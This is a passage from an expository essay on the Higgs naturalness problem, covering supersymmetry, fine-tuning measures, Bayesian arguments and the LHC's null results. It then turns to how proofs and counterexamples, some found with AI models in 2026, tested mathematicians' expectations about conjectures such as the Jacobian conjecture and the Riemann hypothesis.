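The Standard Model on its own may not have a problem, because Λ only stands in for heavy particles that nobody has seen. Wells therefore presents the problem as a paradox that depends on what else exists. Suppose that there are many more particles, some of them extremely heavy, and that they interact with the Higgs boson in the usual ways, with no new kind of symmetry. Suppose also that the constants in their equations could have been different, and that nothing chose them in order to make the Higgs boson light. Then the square of the Higgs mass is the difference between enormous, unrelated numbers, and it ought to be enormous too. Since it isn't, either one of these suppositions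 is false or the numbers happen to agree almost perfectly. (Gravity might cause the same trouble without any heavy particles, but no one has a good enough theory of it to be sure.)

### How supersymmetry removes the corrections

Most physicists who wanted to solve the problem turned to supersymmetry, in which each known particle's partner, or superpartner, has a spin that differs from its own by half a unit. The top quark's partner is the stop. It interacts with the Higgs boson just as strongly as the top quark does, but its correction has the opposite sign, so the parts that grow with Λ² cancel. What remains is proportional to

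(y²/16π²) × (m_stop² − m_top²)

As with the charm quark and the kaons, the mass of a new particle takes the place of the cutoff.

If supersymmetry were exact, each partner would have the same mass as its known counterpart, and the correction to the Higgs mass would vanish. But experimenters would have noticed a spinless particle with the mass of an electron long ago. The symmetry can therefore only be approximate, with partners too heavy for earlier experiments to have produced. If the partners are too heavy, though, the large correction returns.

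Physicists had other reasons to favor supersymmetry. Peskin most liked its explanation of why μ² is negative, as it must be for the Higgs field to give other particles mass. The superpartners would also make the strengths of three forces meet at a single energy, as theories like SU(5) require. But naturalness was the main reason to expect superpartners light enough for the Large Hadron Collider to produce.

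In some rival theories to supersymmetry, the Higgs boson is made of smaller particles. In others, space has extra dimensions and gravity seems weak only because it spreads out into them, so the energy in the table's last row is no longer a real limit. These theories also required new particles at roughly 1 to 3 TeV.

### How much tuning is too much

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed a way to put a number on fine-tuning. If a theory has a parameter x and has to reproduce an observed quantity O, the tuning is

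Δ = |(x/O) × (∂O/∂x)|

For small changes, this is the percentage by which O changes when x changes by 1%. If a theory has several parameters, its value is the largest of these percentages.

Physicists often apply the measure to the mass of the Z boson, one of the particles that carry the weak force. Wells (2018), in *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism*, explains that in supersymmetric theories this mass comes from an equation of the form

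m_Z² = x₁ − x₂

where x₁ and x₂ usually grow with the masses of the superpartners. The Z boson weighs 91.19 GeV, so the left side is about 8,300 GeV². Suppose that x₁ is (1 TeV)², or 1,000,000 GeV². Then x₂ must be about 991,700 GeV², and the two terms cancel until only 0.83% of x₁ is left. The tuning is 1,000,000/8,300, or about 120. If x₁ were 1% larger and x₂ stayed the same, the Z boson would weigh 135 GeV.

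Whether a tuning of 120 is acceptable is a matter of judgement. Barbieri and Giudice set the limit at 10, according to *The life cycle of scientific principles* (Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander, 2025). The table shows the largest contribution to the Z mass that various limits allow.

| Largest tuning allowed | Largest contribution |
|---|---|
| 10 | 290 GeV |
| 100 | 910 GeV |
| 10,000 | 9 TeV |
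| 1,000,000 | 91 TeV |

Theorists who accepted a limit of 10 or even 100 could expect superpartners below about 1 TeV. Peskin recalls that this was the general view before the collider's results, and that the literature on supersymmetry suggested quite strict upper limits on their masses.

### What the collider found

Physicists searched for superpartners with the collider's two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. The mass limits they obtained depend on the type of superpartner and how it decays. In 2018 Wells took the missing superpartners to be heavier than about 1.5 TeV. A contribution of that size to the Z mass means a tuning of about 270, 27 times the 1988 limit. In 2025 Wells described the mass limits as only about ten times the Higgs mass, and certainly not a hundred times.

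Heavier superpartners also weaken another attraction of the theory. Hossenfelder notes that the strengths of the three forces meet less well as the superpartners get heavier, and that some theorists have added terms to the calculation to make the strengths meet again.

Theorists also became more tolerant of tuning. Dardashti and colleagues report that physicists have repeatedly raised the limit, citing Wells, who by 2023 allowed a tuning of up to a million. Some physicists now use the measure of tuning only to compare theories, not to reject them. Raising the limit from 10 to a million increases the allowed masses by a factor of about 300, which puts them far beyond the collider's reach.

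Wells defends the higher limit. He thinks 1 TeV was the superpartner mass above which physicists began to feel uncomfortable. For ruling out supersymmetry as a solution, he thinks the relevant limit is the mass above which we could be sure that the required tuning does not occur in nature, perhaps 1,000 TeV. He concludes that expecting to find superpartners at the collider was "more a hope rather than a rigorous theorem". The distinction is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if he had made it before the search.

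Peskin observes that many theorists now say they never really predicted new particles at the collider, or that they had reasons to think such particles were already excluded. He says he is not one of them, and that physicists should take responsibility for the reasoning that led to the prediction. The limit of 10 had been in print for more than twenty years when the collider began its search, so we needn't rely on anyone's memory of what theorists predicted.

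### Can a constant of nature be improbable?

A tuning of 120 can be read as a 1-in-120 coincidence only if we know how probable different parameter values are. Hossenfelder objects that nobody knows these probabilities, or whether they exist. We have a single set of natural laws and can't observe how often other values occur. Physicists usually assume, often without saying so, that a parameter could have fallen anywhere in a range about one unit wide, and then conclude that a value very close to zero is improbable. If they assumed a range only 10⁻¹⁴ wide, a typical value would be about 10⁻¹⁴. Someone may object that such a narrow range is itself unnatural, but then we need to know how probable different ranges are, which raises the same problem again, without end.

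Hossenfelder's best historical example is the distance to the stars. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year, but early astronomers saw no such shift. The stars would have had to be enormously far away compared with the planets, and opponents of a moving Earth thought this absurd. They had assumed, without evidence, that distances between stars should resemble distances between planets. We now know how stars form and how far apart they usually are, and the Sun's distance from its neighbours is ordinary. Hossenfelder accepts fine-tuning arguments when we have such statistics, but we have none for the constants of nature.

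Wells agrees that naturalness needs a probability distribution, but he doesn't reject naturalness. A simple case from his 2018 paper on skepticism shows why the matter is confusing. Let x₁ and x₂ each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The most likely value of x₁ − x₂ is zero, which can make near-perfect cancellation seem likely, but the chance that the difference lies within 0.001 of zero is only about 0.2%.

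Wells, in *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (2018), calculates the chance of landing anywhere in the finely tuned region as 2/(Δ + 1), where Δ is now the sum of the two parameters' tunings. The chance is about 2% for a tuning above 100 and two in a million for a tuning above a million. He concludes that extreme tuning is generally improbable, as long as the true distribution doesn't have a sharp peak where the two parameters cancel. In 2025 he added that this assumes the constants could have been different, and that if they could not, there is no hierarchy problem and calling the Higgs mass improbable is a fallacy.

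In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024), the philosopher David Wallace argues that physicists can't easily give up the assumption of naturalness. When they explain how a gas behaves from the motion of its molecules, they assume that the molecules did not start in a special arrangement that would later send them all into one corner. They make the same sort of assumption about the constants of nature when they derive large-scale behaviour from small-scale laws. So if unnatural constants are nothing to worry about, explanations of this kind are less secure than we thought.

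Profumo sees an important difference between the two cases. The laws of motion single out a suitable distribution for the molecules, and experimenters can check it on as many gases as they like. Neither is true of the constants. Wallace gives physicists a good reason to want a distribution over the constants, but they can't work out what it is from that reason alone.

### Fowlie's factor of 10³²

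Fowlie thinks that Hossenfelder and Wells are looking for the wrong kind of probability. A computer program that prints either 0 or 1 may be using a random process, or it may be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of π, which could not have been anything else. If we don't know which digit will appear, we would bet at even odds in both cases. The probability describes our ignorance and doesn't require that the digit could have been different. In the same way, we can assign probabilities to an unknown constant even if there is only one universe and its constants are necessary.

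This seems right, and it answers the objection that the constants would need to come from a cosmic lottery. It doesn't tell us which probabilities to assign. Fowlie's calculation is useful because it shows how much depends on that choice. He compares two simplified models of the Z mass:

without large corrections: M_Z² = μ²

with large corrections: M_Z² = Λ² − μ²

Here μ is an unknown mass, and Λ is 10¹⁸ GeV. Fowlie rounds the Z mass to 100 GeV. He assumes that we have no idea how large μ is, so in both models he gives equal weight to every factor of ten in μ.

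Now ask how easily each model gives a Z mass between 100 and 200 GeV. Without the corrections, μ only has to lie between 100 and 200 GeV. With them, it has to match Λ so closely that the permitted values fill a range about one part in 10³² wide. The exact Bayes factor is

M_Z²/(Λ² − M_Z²) ≈ 10⁴/10³⁶ = 10⁻³²

So the observed mass favours the model without large corrections by a factor of 10³². This penalty is an Occam factor.

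Fowlie then tries three changes to the prior that might avoid this result. The first lets μ range more widely in the model without corrections, which spreads out its predictions too. But the range would have to span about 10³² times as many orders of magnitude as in the other model. The second gives much more weight to large values of μ in both models. The Bayes factor then becomes 1, but only because both models now predict a Z mass near 10¹⁸ GeV, which is far too high. The third concentrates the prior for the model with corrections almost exactly where the two terms cancel. This works, but nothing we know about μ would lead us to choose that value before measuring the Z mass.

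Hossenfelder's complaint that the choice of prior determines the result is therefore only partly fair. Many reasonable priors give a huge penalty, and the ones that don't are hard to justify. But all these priors rest on the assumption that μ and Λ are unrelated. If a deeper theory connected the two, their near-agreement would not be a coincidence. Wells describes several speculative attempts to connect very high and very low energies. The factor of 10³² counts against theories in which μ and Λ are unrelated, but it can't show that they are unrelated in nature.

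The number is also not evidence for supersymmetry in particular, because neither of Fowlie's models is a full theory. A world with no heavy particles coupled to the Higgs boson would also lack the large corrections, if gravity doesn't produce them, and would gain the same advantage without superpartners. If supersymmetry is true but has a leftover tuning of about 100 because its superpartners are heavy, then by the same rough arithmetic it loses a factor of 100 and still beats the model with large corrections by about 10³⁰. Someone who took these figures at face value should hardly have cared that the collider found no superpartners, but most physicists did, presumably because they were also comparing supersymmetry with possibilities that Fowlie's two models leave out.

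The remaining issue is the starting odds. Hossenfelder argues that a theory with a new symmetry scores well by adding an assumption, and that the Bayes factor doesn't include a penalty for the assumption itself. Fowlie concedes that one could have reasons to think theories without large corrections 10³² times less plausible at the outset, which would cancel the result, but he replies that evidence that changes the odds by a factor of 10³² is still remarkable.

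The Solomonoff prior halves a theory's starting weight for every extra bit in its description, so a factor of 10³² is worth about 106 bits. A theory with an added symmetry would still be favoured if the symmetry took fewer than 106 extra bits to describe. But the choice of programming language can easily change the length of a description by more than that. Fowlie has shown that naturalness arguments can follow from ordinary probability theory, given certain starting beliefs. A physicist with different starting beliefs could accept his calculation and still not expect new particles.

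### Tuning without probabilities

Profumo accepts Hossenfelder's point about probability but thinks she discards too much. The tuning measure Δ is a derivative that describes how strongly an observed quantity responds to a parameter, and we can calculate it without knowing any probabilities.

The tuning number changes with the way we describe the theory. Profumo's example concerns dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. In one theory, the amount that survives from the early universe depends on the small difference in mass between two kinds of particle. The tuning is about 1.3, which is excellent, if we take the fractional difference as the parameter, but about 48 if we take the two masses as the parameters, even though the physics is the same. In the Z boson example above, the tuning falls from 120 to 60 if we calculate it for the mass instead of its square.

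Profumo argues that something more stable lies behind the number, namely the general form of the relation between parameter and observation. He sorts theories of dark matter into classes by this form:

| How the amount of dark matter depends on the parameter | Typical tuning |
|---|---|
| as a power, such as x² | up to 5 |
| as a single exponential | 15 to 50 |
| more steeply, for example near a resonance | over 1,000 |

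The number varies within a class, but reasonable changes of description don't move a theory from one class to another. This claim depends heavily on his definition of "reasonable", which excludes the fractional mass difference because its logarithm diverges where the two masses are equal. In his example the masses are only nearly equal, so it's debatable whether the rule should apply.

Profumo worked out these classes for dark matter, not the Higgs boson. He also dismisses the huge tuning number for the energy of empty space, because a measure based on percentages always becomes very large when two large terms almost cancel. The Higgs mass involves the same kind of cancellation, so its tuning number seems no more trustworthy. Profumo still thinks naturalness is well grounded for the Higgs boson, but for the separate reason that physics at low energies usually doesn't depend on the details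 of physics at much higher energies.

On Profumo's reading, a large tuning means that an observation pins down a parameter very precisely. In the Z boson example, with x₂ held fixed, measuring m_Z² to within 1% would determine x₁ to about one part in 12,000. That is useful to know, and it involves no claim about what is likely. But it also gives no reason to expect large tunings to be rare in nature. The prediction of new particles at the collider depended on that expectation, so Profumo's reading does not support the use that most physicists made of the number.

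### The energy of empty space

The energy of empty space, also called the cosmological constant, is a worse case for naturalness than the Higgs mass. Known particles should contribute far more energy than astronomers observe, whereas their corrections to the Higgs mass are modest. Even a calculation that stops at the energies of the weak force gives a result about 60 powers of ten too large. The best-known response abandons naturalness. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that if this energy were much larger, space would have expanded too fast for matter to gather into galaxies, and nobody would be here to measure it. If there are many universes with different values, observers will exist only in those where the value is small. Hossenfelder grants that the most likely value on this reasoning agrees well with the measured one, but says that the reasoning replaces a guess about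 the value with a guess about how values are distributed. Profumo agrees that no one inside a single universe can check such a distribution. Weinberg's argument does give a physical reason for an upper limit. It doesn't help much with the Higgs boson, since according to Wells years of work have produced no obvious link between a light Higgs boson and the conditions for life.

### Does the Higgs mass still need explaining?

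Peskin thinks that the debate about cancellations misses the main point. The Standard Model describes the energy V of the Higgs field by

V = μ²|Φ|² + λ|Φ|⁴

where Φ is the strength of the field and λ is a positive number. If μ² were positive, the energy would be lowest where the field is zero, and the field would give no mass to other particles. Because μ² is negative, the lowest energy occurs at some other strength, so the field fills all of space and particles get mass from it. But the Standard Model gives no reason why μ² is negative or why it has the value it does. Physicists simply insert the measured number.

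Peskin was a student of Wilson, who learned a great deal about particles by comparing them with ordinary materials. Magnets and superconductors, like the Higgs field, settle into states that are less symmetrical than the laws behind them. Physicists knew that materials consist of atoms, so they insisted on explaining this by how the atoms behave. Peskin wants a similar mechanism for the Higgs field, and it would require new forces or particles at unexplored energies. Without one, he expects it will be hard to explain other things, such as why the quarks have such different masses.

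This argument requires no probabilities and the collider's results do not refute it, so it is more robust than the usual one, but it is also less specific. We know that magnets consist of atoms, but nobody knows whether anything lies beneath the Higgs field. A mechanism for the Higgs field need not involve particles light enough to find soon. Peskin admits that they must be heavier than expected, and he considers explaining this gap the most promising problem to work on. He describes three existing solutions and says that "no one is very impressed with them".

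A more sceptical view is that physicists are trying to solve a problem that doesn't exist. Branahl (2024), in *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass*, argues that naturalness has worked only for things that are not fundamental. For pions, for example, a large correction was a sign that the particles had parts. At some point physicists will reach something fundamental, and Branahl sees no reason why naturalness should apply there. He takes the Higgs boson's unnatural mass as a sign that they have.

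The pions fit this account well, but the electron doesn't fit so easily. As far as anyone knows, it is as fundamental as the Higgs boson, yet its mass is natural. So a fundamental particle can have a natural mass, and we need another reason to think that the Higgs boson's mass is unnatural because the particle is fundamental. Branahl's view is testable, since experimenters might one day discover that the Higgs boson has parts. For now, he and Peskin have the same facts and disagree about whether to keep looking for an explanation. Peskin's case for looking seems good to me only because a successful explanation would be very valuable, which doesn't make it likely that we can find one.

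### What the null results refute

The searches have ruled out many models, especially versions of supersymmetry with light superpartners, but supersymmetry itself remains possible because the superpartners could be heavier. Hossenfelder says the data exclude a natural explanation of the Higgs mass, but adds that a more complicated one might still exist.

The expectation that something new would appear by about 1 TeV, the part of the argument that mattered for experiments, has so far not been met. Physicists arrived at it by the same method that had given about 3 GeV for the kaons. The kaon estimate, made in the 1960s, was roughly right, but the estimate for the Higgs boson seems to be wrong. A few undiscovered particles could still exist below 1 TeV if they are hard to detect, but most physicists no longer expect to find the ones they looked for because of naturalness.

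The status of the principle itself is less clear. Dardashti and colleagues compare it with the principle of relativity, that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers. When a 2011 experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, because of a fault in the equipment, everyone could see that the result conflicted with relativity. Physicists disagree, however, about how to define naturalness and how much tuning it allows, so no single measurement can contradict it, and its supporters can always raise the limit.

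Evidence can still count against a vague principle. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist thought the collider had an 80% chance of finding new particles if nature avoids fine-tuning, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the collider finds none, the physicist should divide the odds in favour of the principle by four. A physicist who allows fine-tuning of one part in a million would have thought a discovery unlikely whether or not the principle is true, and so has learned little about it from the collider's results.

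That physicist will have to wait a long time for a test. Peskin discusses proposals for a machine that would collide the constituents of matter at 10 TeV and cost around 10 billion dollars. It could make pairs of superpartners weighing up to 5 TeV each. By the rough arithmetic above, that mass corresponds to a tuning of about 3,000.

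## Mathematicians' expectations tested by proof and counterexample

Physicists may wait decades for a machine that can test naturalness further, but mathematicians can sometimes settle a question completely with a proof or a counterexample, and nobody can avoid the result by raising a limit. Many famous conjectures were also in print long before anyone settled them, so we often know what mathematicians expected. They were right about the Riemann hypothesis and wrong about the unit distance conjecture. In both cases, elegance seems to have mattered less to their expectations than patterns in known examples and failed attempts to find an exception.

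### Beautiful proofs, worthwhile concepts and true statements

A mathematician who talks about beauty may be making any of three judgements. One is that a proof, such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, is beautiful. Another is that a concept, such as a group (an abstract description of a set of symmetries), is worth studying. The third is that an unproved statement is true because it would be so beautiful if it were.

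Mathematicians' judgements of beauty can be tested against the truth only when they concern unproved statements. A valid proof establishes its theorem whether or not anyone finds it beautiful, so surveys that ask mathematicians to rate proofs can't show that beauty is a sign of truth. A concept may turn out to be useless, but it is neither true nor false.

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy wrote that "there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". He was writing about which proofs and concepts deserve to last, not whether beautiful conjectures are likely to be true. His main examples were Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and the proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, and nobody had doubted either result for two thousand years. Hardy's claim may be too strong even for proofs and concepts. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken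 proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, but the theorem has remained an accepted part of mathematics for fifty years.

### Euler's pattern and Mertens's tables

Two squares can add up to a square, and three cubes can add up to a cube:

3² + 4² = 5²

3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³

Two cubes never add up to a cube. In 1769 Leonhard Euler expected the pattern to continue, so that it would take at least four smaller fourth powers to add up to a fourth power, at least five fifth powers to add up to a fifth power, and so on. Nobody then knew of four fourth powers that add up to a fourth power, so he was relying almost entirely on the simplicity of the pattern.

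In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found four fifth powers that are enough:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Their paper was two sentences long. Noam Elkies later found three numbers in the millions whose fourth powers add up to another fourth power.

A rough count shows why the exceptions were so hard to find. There are about N⁴/24 ways to choose four numbers up to N. The sum of their fifth powers is around N⁵, where neighbouring fifth powers are about 5N⁴ apart. If the sums fell at random, each would have about a 1 in 5N⁴ chance of being a fifth power. The N⁴ cancels when this chance is multiplied by the number of choices, so a search would have roughly the same small chance of success each time N doubled. Exceptions would therefore be very rare, and nobody working by hand was likely to find one, although a long enough search would probably succeed.

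Franz Mertens had much more data. Take the whole numbers in order and score each one: +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, −1 if it has an odd number, and 0 if any prime factor repeats. (The number 1 scores +1.) Let M(n) be the running total up to n. For example, M(13) = −3. In 1897 Mertens conjectured that for every n above 1

|M(n)| < √n

Mertens's table went up to 10,000. By 1979 others had checked every number up to 7.8 billion without finding an exception. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that the Mertens conjecture is false. They didn't find a specific counterexample, but later work showed that one exists below 10 to the power 10⁴⁰.

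Billions of cases were a small sample because M(n)/√n behaves like a sum of many waves that rise and fall with the logarithm of n, and it passes 1 only when many of them peak together. Going from 10,000 to 7.8 billion multiplies n by almost a million but its logarithm by only 2.5.

By 1985 most experts probably expected this result. In 1942 Albert Ingham had shown that the conjecture would force exact numerical relations among the frequencies of the waves, and nobody had any reason to believe that such relations existed. If the scores behaved like coin tosses, the total would also pass √n repeatedly. The simple formula and the long tables wrongly suggested that the conjecture was true, but most experts had stopped relying on them.

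### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does surprisingly well if we choose the unit cleverly. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways:

1,105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24²

So a point well inside a large grid has 32 others at a distance of √1,105, once we count both directions and both orders. Shrink the grid until that distance equals 1, and there are about 16 such pairs for every point. With larger grids and better-chosen numbers, Erdős obtained about

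n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent creeps down towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, which means that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+ε).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with arrangements of n points that have more than n^(1+ε) unit distances, for an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This ε is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as n grows. The extra factor n^ε stays below 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could have found this version by drawing points or testing examples.

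The construction generalises Erdős's. We can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept that number system and used more and more primes to get more distances, whereas the model fixed the primes and used larger and larger number systems. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who contributed to the paper, says people could easily have missed this because the obvious generalisation is to take bigger and bigger grids in one other number system. That gives Erdős's bound again, with no sign that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample by varying the number system but made no progress.

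Mathematicians had several reasons to believe the unit distance conjecture. Erdős consistently believed it, though he offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Nobody had improved on his grid in eighty years. Timothy Gowers adds that a closely related problem, how few different distances n points can have, had turned out almost exactly as Erdős expected. The unit distance conjecture would have implied that result, so Gowers assumed it would eventually be proved too, and never thought of trying to disprove it.

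Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) attributes belief in the conjecture to an elegant construction that most mathematicians expected to be close to the best possible. But none of the nine mathematicians gives the conjecture's beauty as a reason for believing it. Two of them call the argument that disproved it beautiful, so elegance now favours the counterexample, whatever support it gave the conjecture before.

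The mistaken belief was harmful because it guided what people worked on. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the right expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but they had no particular reason to look. By contrast, according to Arul Shankar, most of the model's recorded reasoning was spent trying to build a counterexample.

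### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns equally many, each given by a polynomial formula. An example is

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

Another polynomial map reverses this one, by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. To test whether a map is reversible near a given point, mathematicians calculate its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or squeezes small regions there. If the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible near that point. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, is that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then a single polynomial map reverses it everywhere.

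The Jacobian conjecture is simple to state and, in one variable, easy to prove. Van den Essen's 1997 survey, *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*, lists it among several "very appealing" open problems and describes evidence in its favour. Stuart Wang had proved it in 1980 for polynomials of degree two or less, and Engelbert Hubbers had confirmed it by computer for one family of cubic maps in four variables. Mathematicians had also published several false proofs.

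Yet almost thirty years before the answer came, van den Essen said in print that he saw grounds for believing the conjecture was false. He had found that it was the same type of problem as the cancellation problem, which he strongly suspected would fail with enough variables. A conjecture about differential equations that would have implied Keller's had also already failed in every dimension above two.

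It came in July 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with separate proof software the same day. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place:

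(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0)

The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. The map's third formula, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, is short enough to check by hand. At the second point it gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains why the counterexample looks like a miracle. Its three formulas have degree up to seven, so their Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients have to vanish. Three general polynomials of this kind have only 360 coefficients in total, 120 each. So many cancellations would have seemed hopelessly unlikely to anyone who treated the coefficients as unrelated numbers.

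But the coefficients are related. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could be the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs produce the same cubic. If we change one pair only slightly, however, we can still tell which factor was which. Once we fix the scale of the two polynomials, multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. The counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication, written in a different form. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why a suitable slice exists, but there are now far fewer coincidences to explain.

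Naturalness arguments about the Higgs mass have the same weakness. Their proponents consider a precise cancellation improbable because the numbers involved seem unrelated, but the 1,329 cancellations here had a common source that nobody had noticed.

It's hard to say how much elegance contributed to belief in the Jacobian conjecture. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, a post on the mathematics blog Quantum Calculus, called it "a beautiful conjecture" after it was disproved, and its appeal surely helps explain why so many people tried to prove it. But a conjecture's appeal can make it popular without convincing specialists that it is true. Tao noted in July that the conjecture was still open in two variables, the case Keller had asked about.

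### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and a standard smooth formula estimates this count with an error of only 3,104. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For ten billion, that square root is 100,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes, and suggested that all its zeros lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to find.

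It is also equivalent to a looser version of the Mertens conjecture. For every ε above zero, M(n) must eventually stay within

|M(n)| < n^(1/2 + ε)

Mertens had proposed the same thing without the ε. His version was simpler and false, while the untidier one is true.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as a statement that "everyone believed was true". Nearly everyone did, but John Littlewood, who had proved important results about the zeta function, wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false. Most mathematicians had better reasons than beauty for disagreeing with him. Computers had located trillions of zeros, all on the critical line. Such evidence could have been misleading, as it was for the Mertens conjecture, but André Weil and Pierre Deligne had also proved close analogues of the hypothesis in other parts of mathematics.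 The elegance of a single line probably encouraged people too, but we can't tell how far elegance alone would have convinced them, because they never had to rely on it.

Mathematicians who believed the Riemann hypothesis were careful about how they used that belief. Yates notes that mathematicians proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". If the hypothesis were proved false, they would know which results to give up.

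Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A weaker form of the hypothesis was proved in October 2026, showing that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked that proof. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a broader version of it. Their proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and it had passed the checks by the next day.

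Hardly anyone would call this proof of the Riemann hypothesis beautiful. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. Hardy would probably have agreed, and mathematicians have a good reason to look for a better proof, but the ugliness of this one doesn't make the hypothesis any less true.

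### Monstrous moonshine

In 1978 John McKay noticed that

196,884 = 196,883 + 1

The left side comes from number theory. It is a coefficient in the j-function, a series that mathematicians had studied since the nineteenth century:

j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + ...

The number 196,883 comes from a different subject. It is the dimension of the smallest space in which the Monster, a group of about 8 × 10⁵³ symmetries, can act without leaving everything fixed. The 1 is the dimension of the trivial case, a space that every symmetry leaves fixed. In 1978 nobody knew of any reason for a connection, and nobody had yet proved that the Monster exists.

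A sensible first guess was that this was a coincidence, like the ones that misled Kepler and Dirac. Then John Thompson looked at further coefficients. The next-smallest space for the Monster has 21,296,876 dimensions, and

21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1

In 1979 John Conway and Simon Norton published a precise conjecture, which they called "monstrous moonshine". It predicted a series like the j-function for each type of symmetry in the Monster. Richard Borcherds proved it in 1992, partly with mathematics from string theory.

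Moonshine supports the practice of following surprising connections, because Conway and Norton committed themselves to it thirteen years before the proof. They could also see at the time how it differed from the failures. McKay's numbers agreed exactly, while Kepler's ratios were off by as much as 12% and Dirac's large numbers agreed only to within a few powers of ten. The first match also led to many more equations that could easily have failed. But we remember moonshine because it worked, and we tend to forget coincidences that came to nothing.

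### Has anyone kept count?

A handful of famous cases isn't enough to estimate how often mathematicians' expectations are right. Erdős's problems seem a better sample, since he posed more than a thousand and many are now solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's website between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier. The tracking page *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows the resolved share rising from 35.5% to 47.2% since its first snapshot. In October 2026 OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which, as Epoch AI notes, settled many more of the problems.

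None of these figures separates answers that people expected from answers that surprised them. The tracking page counts a problem as resolved whether someone proved it, disproved it or settled it in another way. Even separate totals for proofs and disproofs wouldn't show which answers were expected, because Erdős often asked whether something was true without saying what he thought. Nobody seems to have counted how many conjectures were resolved as expected and how many were not, either for his problems or for mathematics generally.

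Such a count would need care because famous open problems are not typical conjectures. No attempt to prove a false conjecture can succeed, so if people mostly look for proofs, false conjectures make up a growing share of the open ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 out of 100 conjectures are true, and that mathematicians prove 60 of the true ones but find counterexamples to only 2 of the 10 false ones. Of the 38 conjectures still open, 8 are false, which is 21%, or about twice the original share. A long failure to prove a conjecture should therefore make us a little less confident that it is true, but people working on the unit distance problem seem to have become more confident.

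AI has probably distorted the recent record too. Gowers suggests that models have an advantage on certain kinds of problem, partly because they can put a lot of effort into proving things that look unlikely. The surprises of 2026 may therefore include a large share of all the false conjectures that nobody had seriously tried to refute. These surprises don't show that mathematicians' expectations are usually wrong.

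Experts could create a better record by writing down their expectations before problems are solved. Bloom chose 68 of his favourite Erdős problems for a test of AI models. Epoch AI says he considered them significant and difficult, and all of them were open in August 2026. If several mathematicians gave a probability for each answer and noted whether elegance was among their reasons, we could compare their judgements with the results.

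### How proof corrects taste

A proof, once found, corrects mistaken expectations very effectively. Anyone with basic calculus and some patience can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. A physicist who likes supersymmetry can suppose that the missing particles are heavier, but a mathematician who liked that conjecture can only ask whether some narrower statement is true.

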